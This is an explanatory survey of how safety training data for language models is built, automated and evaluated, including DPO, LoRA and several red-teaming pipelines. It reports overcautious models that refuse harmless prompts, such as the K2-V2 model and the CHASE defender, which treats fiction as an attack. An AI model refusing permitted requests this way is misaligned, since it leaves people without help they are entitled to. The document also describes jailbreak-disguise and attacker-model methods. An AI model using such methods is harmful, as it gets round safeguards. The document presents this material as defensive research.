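# Automated and human-curated safety data for aligning language models, and how to verify them

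## What is safety data, and how does it change a model?

Safety data is what developers use to train a language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them in some other safe way. It consists of prompts (what a user might type), responses (what a model might answer) and labels, which record whether a response is safe or which of two responses is better. People can write and label this data once and publish it as a dataset for many developers to reuse. Language models can also write the prompts, answer them and score the answers, and can repeat the process whenever the model being trained changes. This automated route looks attractive to a developer with little money, few processors and no annotation staff, but it is harder to say how far such a developer can rely on it.

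Models need this training because a base model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people with very different goals and skills wrote that text, and that not all of it is worth imitating.

### One harmful request, from prompt to changed behaviour

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give a short example in *Constitutional AI*. The prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained only to be helpful agrees at once and names an app, which the researchers invented. They then tell the same model to criticise its answer, and its criticism mentions invasion of privacy and possible illegality. Finally, they tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the break-in and warns of legal trouble.

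A label turns the prompt and its two candidate responses into data. It can mark the refusal as safe and the first answer as unsafe, or it can mark the refusal as the better of the two. Labeling can be harder when safety and helpfulness conflict. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to get poisons, and one response complies while the other refuses. Separate labels for safety and helpfulness mark the refusal as safer and the compliant answer as more helpful. A single overall label has to combine these judgments, and in this example it ranks the refusal higher.

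The simplest training step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the good response more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT does not use the bad response. Over thousands of examples, the model develops a general tendency to respond in similar ways, including to requests outside the training set.

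The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can measure the change. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter versions the harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench. The base model answered 39.0% of them unsafely, compared with 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% for the finished chat model. We cannot attribute the whole fall to safety data, because only about 5% of the SFT examples concerned safety. The rest taught chat, mathematics, coding and many other skills.

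### Learning from pairs: reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, so it includes the bad answer that SFT doesn't use. The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model, which scores each response so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a labeller would pick. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This works, but it requires training several models and sampling from one of them throughout.

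Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the other one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. The score $s(y)$ is positive if training has made a response more probable and negative if less probable. The logistic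 function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

The two models are identical at the start, so for the wifi pair the fraction is 1 for both responses, both scores are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the break-in advice, the loss drops to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

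The label affects this formula only by determining which response is $y_w$. The formula is the same whether a person or a program chose $y_w$, and whether or not $y_w$ is good in itself, so a bad label trains the model just as efficiently as a good one.

### How to score safety, and why refusing everything looks perfect

Most safety tests use a judge, which is any model that labels or scores responses in place of a person. Latif and colleagues used a general-purpose Claude model. Others use a guard model, which is a judge trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. WildGuard, the guard model behind many of Olmo 3's published safety scores, separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A response can be both harmful and a refusal. For example, an audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) found responses that open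 with a refusal and then provide the harmful help.

The test prompts often come from red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model behave unsafely. Many are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as a story or role-play, to get past the model's training. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that lead to an unsafe response.

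A safety test has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well as attack success rate, because a program that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero but nobody would use it. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. A program that always refuses would score 44%, since it would be right only on the unsafe prompts.

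Real models come close to this extreme. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes test results for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter open model used for comparison. K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful jailbreaks in a test called WildJailbreak, but it answered only 5.7% of the test's harmless prompts, which are written in the same elaborate style. Yet it scored 87.9% on XSTest, whose prompts are plainer. It had apparently learned to treat a jailbreak's style as the sign of danger, and a developer who ran only XSTest would have missed the problem.

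### LoRA, the cheap way to fine-tune

Updating every parameter of a model takes about 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, according to a rule of thumb in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 128 gigabytes, far more than ordinary hardware has. Small developers mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, a method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

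Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory mainly because the training algorithm stores extra values for every parameter it updates and none for the frozen ones. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its original speed. Li and colleagues report that individuals can now fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model this way on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

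In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a small correction can make a model safe enough, with 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe responses. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were as follows.

| Training on the 4,000 safety examples | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Mathematics score | Conversation score (out of 10) |
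|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| SFT, all parameters | 0.05% | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| SFT, LoRA | 7.80% | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.40% | 71.6 | 7.71 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone nearly eliminated successful attacks on Qwen but made the model less capable. Llama 3.1 8B lost even more ability, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54 to 9. When the researchers read outputs from models damaged this way, they found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Fine-tuning Qwen with LoRA instead preserved nearly all of its ability but made it somewhat less safe than full fine-tuning did. Mistral-7B, the third model in the study, still lost about 6% of its knowledge score with LoRA. The ability tests covered conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code, but they didn't measure how often models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they don't show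 whether the LoRA models over-refuse.

### From crowdworkers to written principles

Paid crowdworkers produced the first large collections of safety data for chat models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 American crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and try to make them behave badly. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so each attack also produced preference pairs for a reward model. The researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and released 38,961 attacks. The system that was hardest to attack generated sixteen answers and kept those the reward model scored as least harmful. It tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

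Earlier in 2022 the company had collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues report that when labelling replies to harmful prompts, crowdworkers rewarded evasive ones. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's. People wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. The model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, as with the wifi request, and was then trained on the rewritten answers with SFT. Next, the model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The reward model was trained on those choices. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to those that had learned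 harmlessness from human labels. The method still relied on crowdworkers for the red-team prompts and the helpfulness labels.

### Where an open model gets its safety data now

Few developers say exactly what they train on, but Ettinger and colleagues do in the Olmo 3 report of December 2025. For the SFT stage, they reused the safety prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3, and wrote no new ones. The prompts come from three public datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The SFT data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering had 2.27 million examples, of which about 90,000 were safety examples. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the responses to the safety prompts.

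The Olmo team needed pairs of preferred and rejected responses for the DPO stage. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis*, describe two ways for machines to make such pairs. One is to sample several answers and have a model rank them. The other is to produce one answer that ought to be better and one that ought to be worse. The Olmo team used both for its chat model, but mainly the second. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. No human or model judged which response in those pairs was safer.

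In mathematics, a bigger model usually gives the better answer, but on a harmful request it may just comply more competently. The scores suggest a problem of this kind. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, refusals of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts fell from 83.5% after SFT to 51.5% after DPO. Answers to its harmless look-alikes rose from 86.9% to 99.6%, and the model also did slightly better on HarmBench, a set of mostly undisguised harmful requests. DPO therefore nearly eliminated over-refusal on these prompts but weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Two outside teams also found that safety declined. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) audited the preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training* and found that a model trained on it resisted jailbreaks less well than its SFT predecessor. Latif and colleagues measured more unsafe answers after DPO in both the chat and reasoning versions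 of the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Three contrasts that often run together

Discussions of "human" and "automated" safety data tend to mix up three separate choices.

One question is whether people or machines make the labels, and the answer is often both. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, people and AI labelled the answers jointly, and two language models wrote over three quarters of the prompts, although its subtitle includes "human preference".

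Safety data also differs in whether it stays fixed or follows the model. A static dataset is the same for every model that trains on it, while adaptive data targets the current model's failures. Either kind can be written by people or machines. The crowdworkers of 2022 produced adaptive data by probing a live model, and could change tactics when an attack failed. Olmo 3's machine-written answers to old prompts are automated but not adaptive.

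The remaining choice is whether the responses come from the target model (the model that is to become safer) or another model. The original DPO method samples both responses from the target model, so it trains on text the model might actually write. When the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first to reduce the mismatch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's developers included responses from their own development models. Olmo 3 relies on responses from Qwen. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a mixture in which the target model writes three answers to each harmful prompt, plus a refusal forced by a system instruction. The forced refusal guarantees a safe answer even from a model that would never refuse unprompted.

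| Data | Labels from | Fixed or adaptive prompts | Responses from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Adaptive | The developer's own models |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | A model applying written principles | Fixed | The model in training |
| Ji and colleagues | People and AI jointly | Fixed | Other models (Llama family) |
| Ettinger and colleagues, DPO stage | Model size, or a GPT-4.1 judge | Fixed | Mostly other developers' models |

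Results are hard to attribute because any two of these rows differ in more than one column. Olmo 3's weaker resistance to jailbreaks after DPO might come from using model size as a proxy for safety, from old prompts, or from responses that Olmo would never have written itself, and we can't tell which from the published scores. Measuring the value of human labels would require an experiment that changes only the labeller and keeps the prompts and responses the same.

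## How does an automated pipeline make safety data?

Olmo 3 paired answers from a large model with answers from a small one without checking which was safer. Pipelines built specifically for safety usually use another model to judge which answer is safer. These pipelines differ mainly in where the prompts come from and in whether the target model's failures influence the next prompts. The simplest ones run once, without using the target model, and produce a dataset that any model can train on.

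### Generators that run once

Safety training makes it hard to get harmful prompts from a strong chat model, and the model also refuses to write the bad answers that a preference pair needs. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) avoids these problems by starting with existing harmful text and working backwards to the prompts.

The pipeline starts with posts and comments in four categories: hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activities. A LLaMA model, fine-tuned on real ChatGPT conversations to produce the prompt from the response, writes a prompt that each post or comment could have answered. The post or comment becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 discards prompts that would be safe to answer and writes a preferred response to each of the others. It then grades its own responses, and the pipeline drops the bad ones.

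The filters kept 10,254 pairs out of 22,217 candidates. They kept 65% for hate speech but only 28% for self-harm, perhaps because many posts about self-harm come from people describing their own distress. One of the researchers checked 200 pairs and found 97% of the prompts valid and 99% of the preferred responses appropriate, but many of those responses were the same one-line apology. The rejected responses were things people had posted online, so a chat model trained on these pairs may mostly learn to avoid text it was unlikely to write anyway.

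Pipelines that generate new prompts from old ones tend to repeat the same topics. In the standard method, Self-Instruct, a model takes a few existing prompts, writes more like them, and adds the results to the pool. Nothing tracks what the whole dataset covers, so the pipeline keeps adding to common topics without filling the gaps. *DATA ADVISOR* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) adds a model that keeps a running summary of the safety issues covered so far, identifies one gap, and passes it to the generator. In the paper's example, the first prompts cover self-harm, violence and illegal activities. The advisor identifies cyberbullying as a gap, and the next prompt is about spreading rumours about someone online.

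Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts this way with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Llama 2 Chat, which already had safety training, wrote the responses. To measure repetition, they calculated the share of eight-word sequences in the prompts that were distinct, which was 91.8% for Data Advisor and no more than 42% for Self-Instruct. Models trained on the Data Advisor prompts also scored higher on safety, by 10.1 points on one test set and 4.6 on another. The researchers mixed 9,000 ordinary instructions into the training data. Without them, a Mistral model gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, but its general-knowledge score fell below that of the base model.

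Another way to avoid gaps is to plan the coverage in advance. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline from the company Enkrypt AI that starts from an existing list of harms with 6 categories and 32 subcategories. A model expands the list into finer topics and writes a text about each. It then derives prompts from the texts, in several common jailbreak styles, and adds responses. Basing each prompt on its own text keeps the prompts from converging on a few stock phrasings. The pipeline produced 51,000 prompts with responses on more than 1,500 topics.

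All three generators can cover a topic well without showing whether the target model has trouble with it. Wang and colleagues deliberately treat the target model as unknown so that their data will suit any model. *SAGE-RT* reports successful attacks on leading models in more than 27 of the 32 subcategories, but in only a little over 58 of the 279 finest ones. Many of its prompts may therefore do little to improve a given model, which matters to a developer who can train on only a few thousand examples.

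### One round of Self-MOA

Adaptive pipelines test each batch of prompts on the target model before generating the next. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, March 2026) describes one called Self-MOA, built at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore. The researchers tried it on four chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, so that any safety they measured later would come from the pipeline. A developer using Self-MOA would skip this step, but the researchers warn that the results may then differ.

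Two helper models write the test prompts. One turns a harmful prompt into a new, related one, and the other rewrites the new prompt so that its purpose is less obvious. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The pipeline samples 1,000 harmful prompts from its pool.
2. The first helper writes a variant of each prompt. The pipeline drops variants that it has seen before or that share too many word sequences with existing text. The second helper disguises the rest.
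3. The target model writes several responses to each disguised prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
4. Two judges score every response. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, scores safety, and UltraLM-13B scores helpfulness.
5. If any response to a prompt is both unsafe and helpful, the prompt counts as a successful attack. The variant behind it joins the pool for later rounds.
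6. The pipeline sorts the responses to each prompt by helpfulness. It pairs the most helpful with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least, and so on. It skips prompts whose responses all score about the same, and drops pairs whose two scores are too close.
7. Once 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the target model trains on them with LoRA. The pipeline then empties the store of pairs and continues with the updated model.

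Step 5 requires a helpful response because an unsafe but useless answer does not show much of a weakness. The pipeline also retrains the two helpers on the successful attacks after every 1,000 successes. As the target model learns to resist one kind of prompt, the helpers can move towards another. Self-MOA took most of this procedure from an earlier red-teaming system, which put all of its new variants back into the pool, including those that failed.

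The pipeline uses the target model's failures to choose its next prompts. But in step 6, it builds preference pairs for training from any prompt whose responses have different enough helpfulness or safety scores, including prompts that the target model handled safely every time.

Saha and colleagues ran 15 rounds for each model, but Qwen's responses produced enough pairs for only five training stages. Llama had seven stages, and the two Gemma models had seven and eight. A developer therefore can't know in advance exactly how much data a run will produce.

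### How the loss combines safety and helpfulness

In every pair, Self-MOA marks the more helpful response as the preferred one, even when it is the less safe of the two. Safety enters through an extra term in the loss, called a margin. The idea comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, who extended DPO to more than one objective. With helpfulness and safety as the two objectives, their loss for one pair is:

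$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,] \;-\; \frac{w_s}{w_h}\,[\,r(y_c) - r(y_r)\,]\Big)$$

As in DPO, $s(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made a response, and $r(y)$ is the response's safety score. The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. The weights for helpfulness and safety, $w_h$ and $w_s$, add up to 1. If the chosen response is less safe than the rejected one, the second bracket is negative. Subtracting it makes the expression larger, so the loss is already low and training changes little. If the chosen response is safer, the loss is high and training pushes the model strongly towards it.

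Saha and colleagues set the weights to 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies everything by 100, and in their first runs this caused very large updates. They removed the division, which gives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Self-MOA}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r) - 0.99\,(r(y_c) - r(y_r))\,]\big)$$

The helpfulness weight of 0.01 no longer appears anywhere in this formula.

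To illustrate the change, suppose the prompt is the request to break into a neighbour's wifi, disguised as research for a novel, and it gets two responses. One gives working instructions and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. The other flatly refuses and scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. A higher safety score means a safer response here. The paper is inconsistent about the score's direction, but the margin works as intended only if higher means safer.

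The instructions are more helpful, so they become the chosen response. The safety difference is 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9, and multiplying by 0.99 gives a margin of −0.891. Before training, the two $s$ terms are zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.089 and the loss is 0.65, compared with 0.69 for plain DPO. The strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative of that expression, which is 0.478 here and 0.5 in plain DPO. The margin therefore weakens the push towards the break-in instructions by about 4% but does not reverse it.

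If the safe response had also explained how to ask the neighbour for guest access, and had scored 0.95 for helpfulness, it would have been the chosen response, with a margin of +0.891 and a strength of 0.522. Training would then have pushed the model towards the safe response, but mainly because the helpfulness score decided which response was chosen.

In the original loss of Zhou and colleagues, with the same weights and scores, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 89 in the first case, so the model learns practically nothing from the dangerous pair. In the second case it is −89, and the update is at full strength. Removing the division made training stable, but it also removed most of the influence of the safety score. The score's influence is weaker partly because $\beta$ multiplies the margin in Self-MOA's printed formula but not in the original. Without that multiplication, the first pair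 would still push the model towards the instructions, with a strength of 0.29.

Under this loss, a model can become safer mainly through pairs in which the more helpful response is also the safer one. Saha and colleagues report safer models, so such pairs were presumably common. If so, much of the safety gain comes from the helpfulness judge's choices, and the weight of 0.99 is a misleading guide to the pipeline's priorities. A developer who wants to reuse Self-MOA should check how often the chosen response is the less safe one, and could drop those pairs.

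### ARES repairs the reward model as well

Self-MOA retrains the target model and the two helpers, but not its judges. If a judge consistently misjudges some kind of answer, the pipeline can keep producing bad pairs indefinitely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in systems that use a reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of harmful answer, the target model will learn to give it.

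ARES, published in April 2026, looks for weaknesses in both models at once. It generates tests with an 8-billion-parameter model that its publisher has modified to stop refusing requests. The model combines a harmful topic, an identity for the person asking, a task and a justification into a plausible prompt. It also writes a harmful response and a safe response to that prompt. A guard model discards prompts that are not harmful.

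Two checks follow. The target model answers the prompt, and a judge rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared responses, and the harmful one should score lower. Scoring prepared responses can reveal a fault in the reward model even when the target model behaves well. The combination of results determines which model needs the example:

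| Target model | Reward model | Which model trains on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers safely | Scores harmful content too highly | Reward model |
| Answers harmfully | Scores harmful content low, as it should | Target model |
| Answers harmfully | Scores harmful content too highly | Both |

The last row is the most dangerous because no part of the system would correct the harmful answer. Further training would reinforce it.

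ARES repairs the reward model first, because otherwise the target model would train on scores already known to be faulty. It fine-tunes the reward model on pairs of safe and harmful responses from its failures. The target model then trains on the prompts it got wrong, and the repaired reward model scores its new answers.

Both repairs also use two published datasets, one for general helpfulness and one, FalseReject, for preventing over-refusal. When Liang and colleagues left out FalseReject, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%. Training a model on its failures to refuse evidently teaches it to refuse more in general, unless other training data counteracts this.

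ARES adapts by changing how often it uses each ingredient of a prompt. It begins by choosing topics, identities, tasks and justifications at random. After a successful attack, it multiplies the weights of the ingredients involved by

$$1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{h}{5} + 0.2\cdot\min\Big(\frac{q}{40},\,1\Big)$$

where $h$ is the judge's harm rating and $q$ is the reward model's score. An attack with a harm rating of 5 and a reward of 20 raises the weights by 30%. The largest possible increase is 40%, for an attack that badly fools both models. A cap stops any single ingredient from taking over, and related ingredients in the same category also become more likely. This targeting seems to help: with random choice throughout, the share of safe answers on HarmBench was 88% instead of 95%.

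The judge in ARES helps to select the examples that repair the reward model, so a type of harm that the judge misses will be rare in those examples. This weakens Liang and colleagues' argument that judge errors can't feed back into the system because the judge only helps to find failures and the reward model does the scoring during repair. ARES can also only combine ingredients on its list, which covers single text messages but not long conversations or tool use.

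### Self-play

Self-MOA's helpers learn by imitating attacks that worked. In self-play, an attacker model earns rewards for getting unsafe answers out of a defender, and the defender trains on the attacker's latest prompts, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. The name comes from game-playing programs that improved by playing against themselves. Unlike chess or Go, where the rules determine who won, self-play for safety needs a judge to decide whether an answer was harmful.

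In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) respond to that difficulty by training the judge too. They start from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and update the attacker, defender and judge in turn. All three learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each receives a score, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

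The attacker rewrites harmful requests and gets more reward if a rewrite works against several models. The rewrite also has to preserve the meaning of the original request, and the attacker loses reward if it resembles earlier successful rewrites. Without that penalty, the attacker could keep using a single trick, and the defender would learn to resist only that trick.

The defender scores −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a response that is both safe and useful. A defender that refuses everything therefore scores higher than an unsafe one but never gets a positive reward. This discourages empty refusals more directly than Self-MOA's margin does, but it applies only to the attacker's harmful prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the defender kept its reasoning and coding abilities, but those tests do not measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

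The evaluator learns to distinguish the three kinds of response from examples produced in the contest. Several other models vote on whether each response is safe, and further models judge whether the safe ones are useful. Voting reduces the influence of one model's mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses only an attacker and a defender, with separate models scoring them. The attacker sees no examples of jailbreaks and has to discover its own by trial and error. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting an answer and one for keeping to the original request. An attacker can easily get an answer by dropping the harmful part of the request, and multiplying the scores keeps the reward for doing so low. A rewrite that scores 0.9 for getting an answer and 0.1 for keeping to the request earns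 only 0.09, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.5.

The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, needed two stages of training because GRPO learns from differences in score between responses to the same prompt. At the start, Llama refused nearly all the plain harmful requests and answered nearly all the disguised ones, so the responses to any one prompt had similar scores and GRPO had little to learn from. It still raised refusals of the disguised requests from 0% to 48%. For the second stage, the researchers sampled many more responses with extra randomness and fine-tuned the model on the best refusal for each prompt. If there were no refusals, another model wrote one. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary harmless instructions with helpful answers.

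CHASE tests whether the source of the prompts matters. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained one defender on prompts from their own attacker and another, in the same way, on prompts from an existing attack method called PAIR. They then tried five published attack methods, including PAIR, on both defenders and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much real help an answer gives to a harmful request. The average score fell by 43.2% for the defender trained against the CHASE attacker and by 28.6% for the one trained on PAIR prompts. The second defender resisted PAIR very well but improved much less against most of the other attacks. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn to recognize those attacks instead of the harm in a request.

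The self-play defender also learned too narrow a lesson. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and only 8% of those that mention harmless violence in settings such as games and stories. The attacker had often disguised harmful requests as fiction, and the defender came to treat fiction itself as a sign of an attack. K2-V2 had a similar problem with the style of jailbreaks. The harmless examples in the second stage were plain instructions, so they probably did little to teach the defender the difference between a disguised request and a real question about a game. The researchers describe these refusals as an understandable trade-off for resisting jailbreaks. They would be a serious drawback in a general assistant, particularly since the defender's score on a conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

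Further cycles made the defender harder to attack, with diminishing returns. The average StrongREJECT score had fallen by 43% after one cycle, 66% after two and 76% after three.

### Where people remain

Saha and colleagues call Self-MOA "fully automated", and no person labels its preference pairs. But the loop needs material to start from. Its 12,400 harmful prompts come from seven existing collections, sorted into 14 categories based on OpenAI's usage rules. Another 10,000 sentence pairs train the helper that writes variants. The helper that disguises prompts learns from 300 pairs that people wrote by hand, all of which had got past the defences of GPT-4o-mini. The other pipelines have starting material of their own:

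| Pipeline | What it starts from |
|---|---|
| Safer-Instruct, Shi and colleagues | Harmful posts and comments, and real ChatGPT conversations |
| Data Advisor, Wang and colleagues | A small set of prompts and written principles for the dataset |
| SAGE-RT, Kumar and colleagues | A list of harms with 32 subcategories |
| Self-MOA, Saha and colleagues | 12,400 prompts, 10,000 sentence pairs and 300 handwritten pairs |
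| ARES, Liang and colleagues | A list of prompt ingredients, plus datasets for helpfulness and over-refusal |
| TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues | 200 prompts from HarmBench and nine templates for rewriting them |
| CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues | 1,000 prompts from existing safety datasets |

Not all of this is human work. One of Self-MOA's seven collections, for example, came from an earlier AI-assisted pipeline. But the table understates how much people contributed at earlier stages. Safer-Instruct needed no annotators of its own because its hate speech came from a collection of 39,565 comments that 7,912 paid annotators had already labelled.

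Automated judges also rely on earlier human work, which is easy to overlook. A guard model such as Llama Guard learns what counts as unsafe from labelled examples and a written list of categories. When it replaces an annotator, it applies the decisions of the people who wrote and labelled that material. Similarly, Data Advisor takes its refusals from Llama 2 Chat, and Safer-Instruct uses GPT-4's, so their datasets inherit the developers' choices about when and how those models should refuse.

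People also set the numbers used to judge responses. They chose, for example, a weight of 0.99 for safety in Self-MOA and a score of 0 for a plain refusal in TriPlay-RL. Such choices affect every example the pipeline produces, whereas an annotator's mistake affects only one. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of principles for other uses of Data Advisor to applied researchers and legal experts.

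Finally, people check samples of the results. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions in ARES, and three of the CHASE researchers did the same for 100 responses. Four annotators rated the finished Self-MOA models on 30 prompts per model. These samples are small, but without them all the evidence that the pipelines work would come from other models.

A small developer can reuse most of this human work. The prompt collections and guard models are often free to download, and the handwritten examples do not have to be rewritten for each new target model. The developer still has to decide what the model should refuse and needs a way to notice harms that are missing from the borrowed material.

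A model can also write the safety rules. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a Qwen3 model a small set of prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The model writes a guideline for telling them apart, tests it on further prompts it generated, and revises it based on its mistakes. It then trains on its own responses, with no human-written policy and no human labels beyond the first set. The quality of the guideline depends heavily on the model, though. The 4-billion-parameter version wrote a rule that treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer. Its combined score for handling harmful and harmless prompts was 77.6%, which rose to 92.8% when the researchers gave it the guideline written by the 8-billion-parameter version.

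## How good are human-curated safety datasets, and how much is needed?

Many automated pipelines start from prompts in published safety datasets. A small developer could also skip the pipeline and train directly on one of these datasets. Three of the best known are Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. All three took a lot of human work, but language models wrote the responses.

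### Who wrote, answered and labelled the prompts

HH-RLHF contains the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic collected before it turned to written principles. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how American crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of them with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful response, while red-teamers picked the more harmful one, as in the study by Ganguli and colleagues. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. Choosing the more harmful response explores bad behaviour thoroughly, but the researchers concluded that it teaches good behaviour poorly, and they advise others to let workers steer towards the better response. They collected about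 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

The researchers selected workers for writing quality and did not check label accuracy. When they later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* by having Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, answer the opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations. More than 70 crowdworkers then checked the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers also ranked the answers to each question separately by helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset's advertised size of 333,963 question-answer pairs includes repeats, because several workers labelled each pair. It has 99,734 distinct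 pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts.

The workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless. If every question has one right answer and workers make mistakes independently, a single worker would be right about 90% of the time on safety and 73% on the ranking. Developers who need preference pairs may therefore do better to combine an answer labelled safe with one labelled unsafe than to rely on the rankings.

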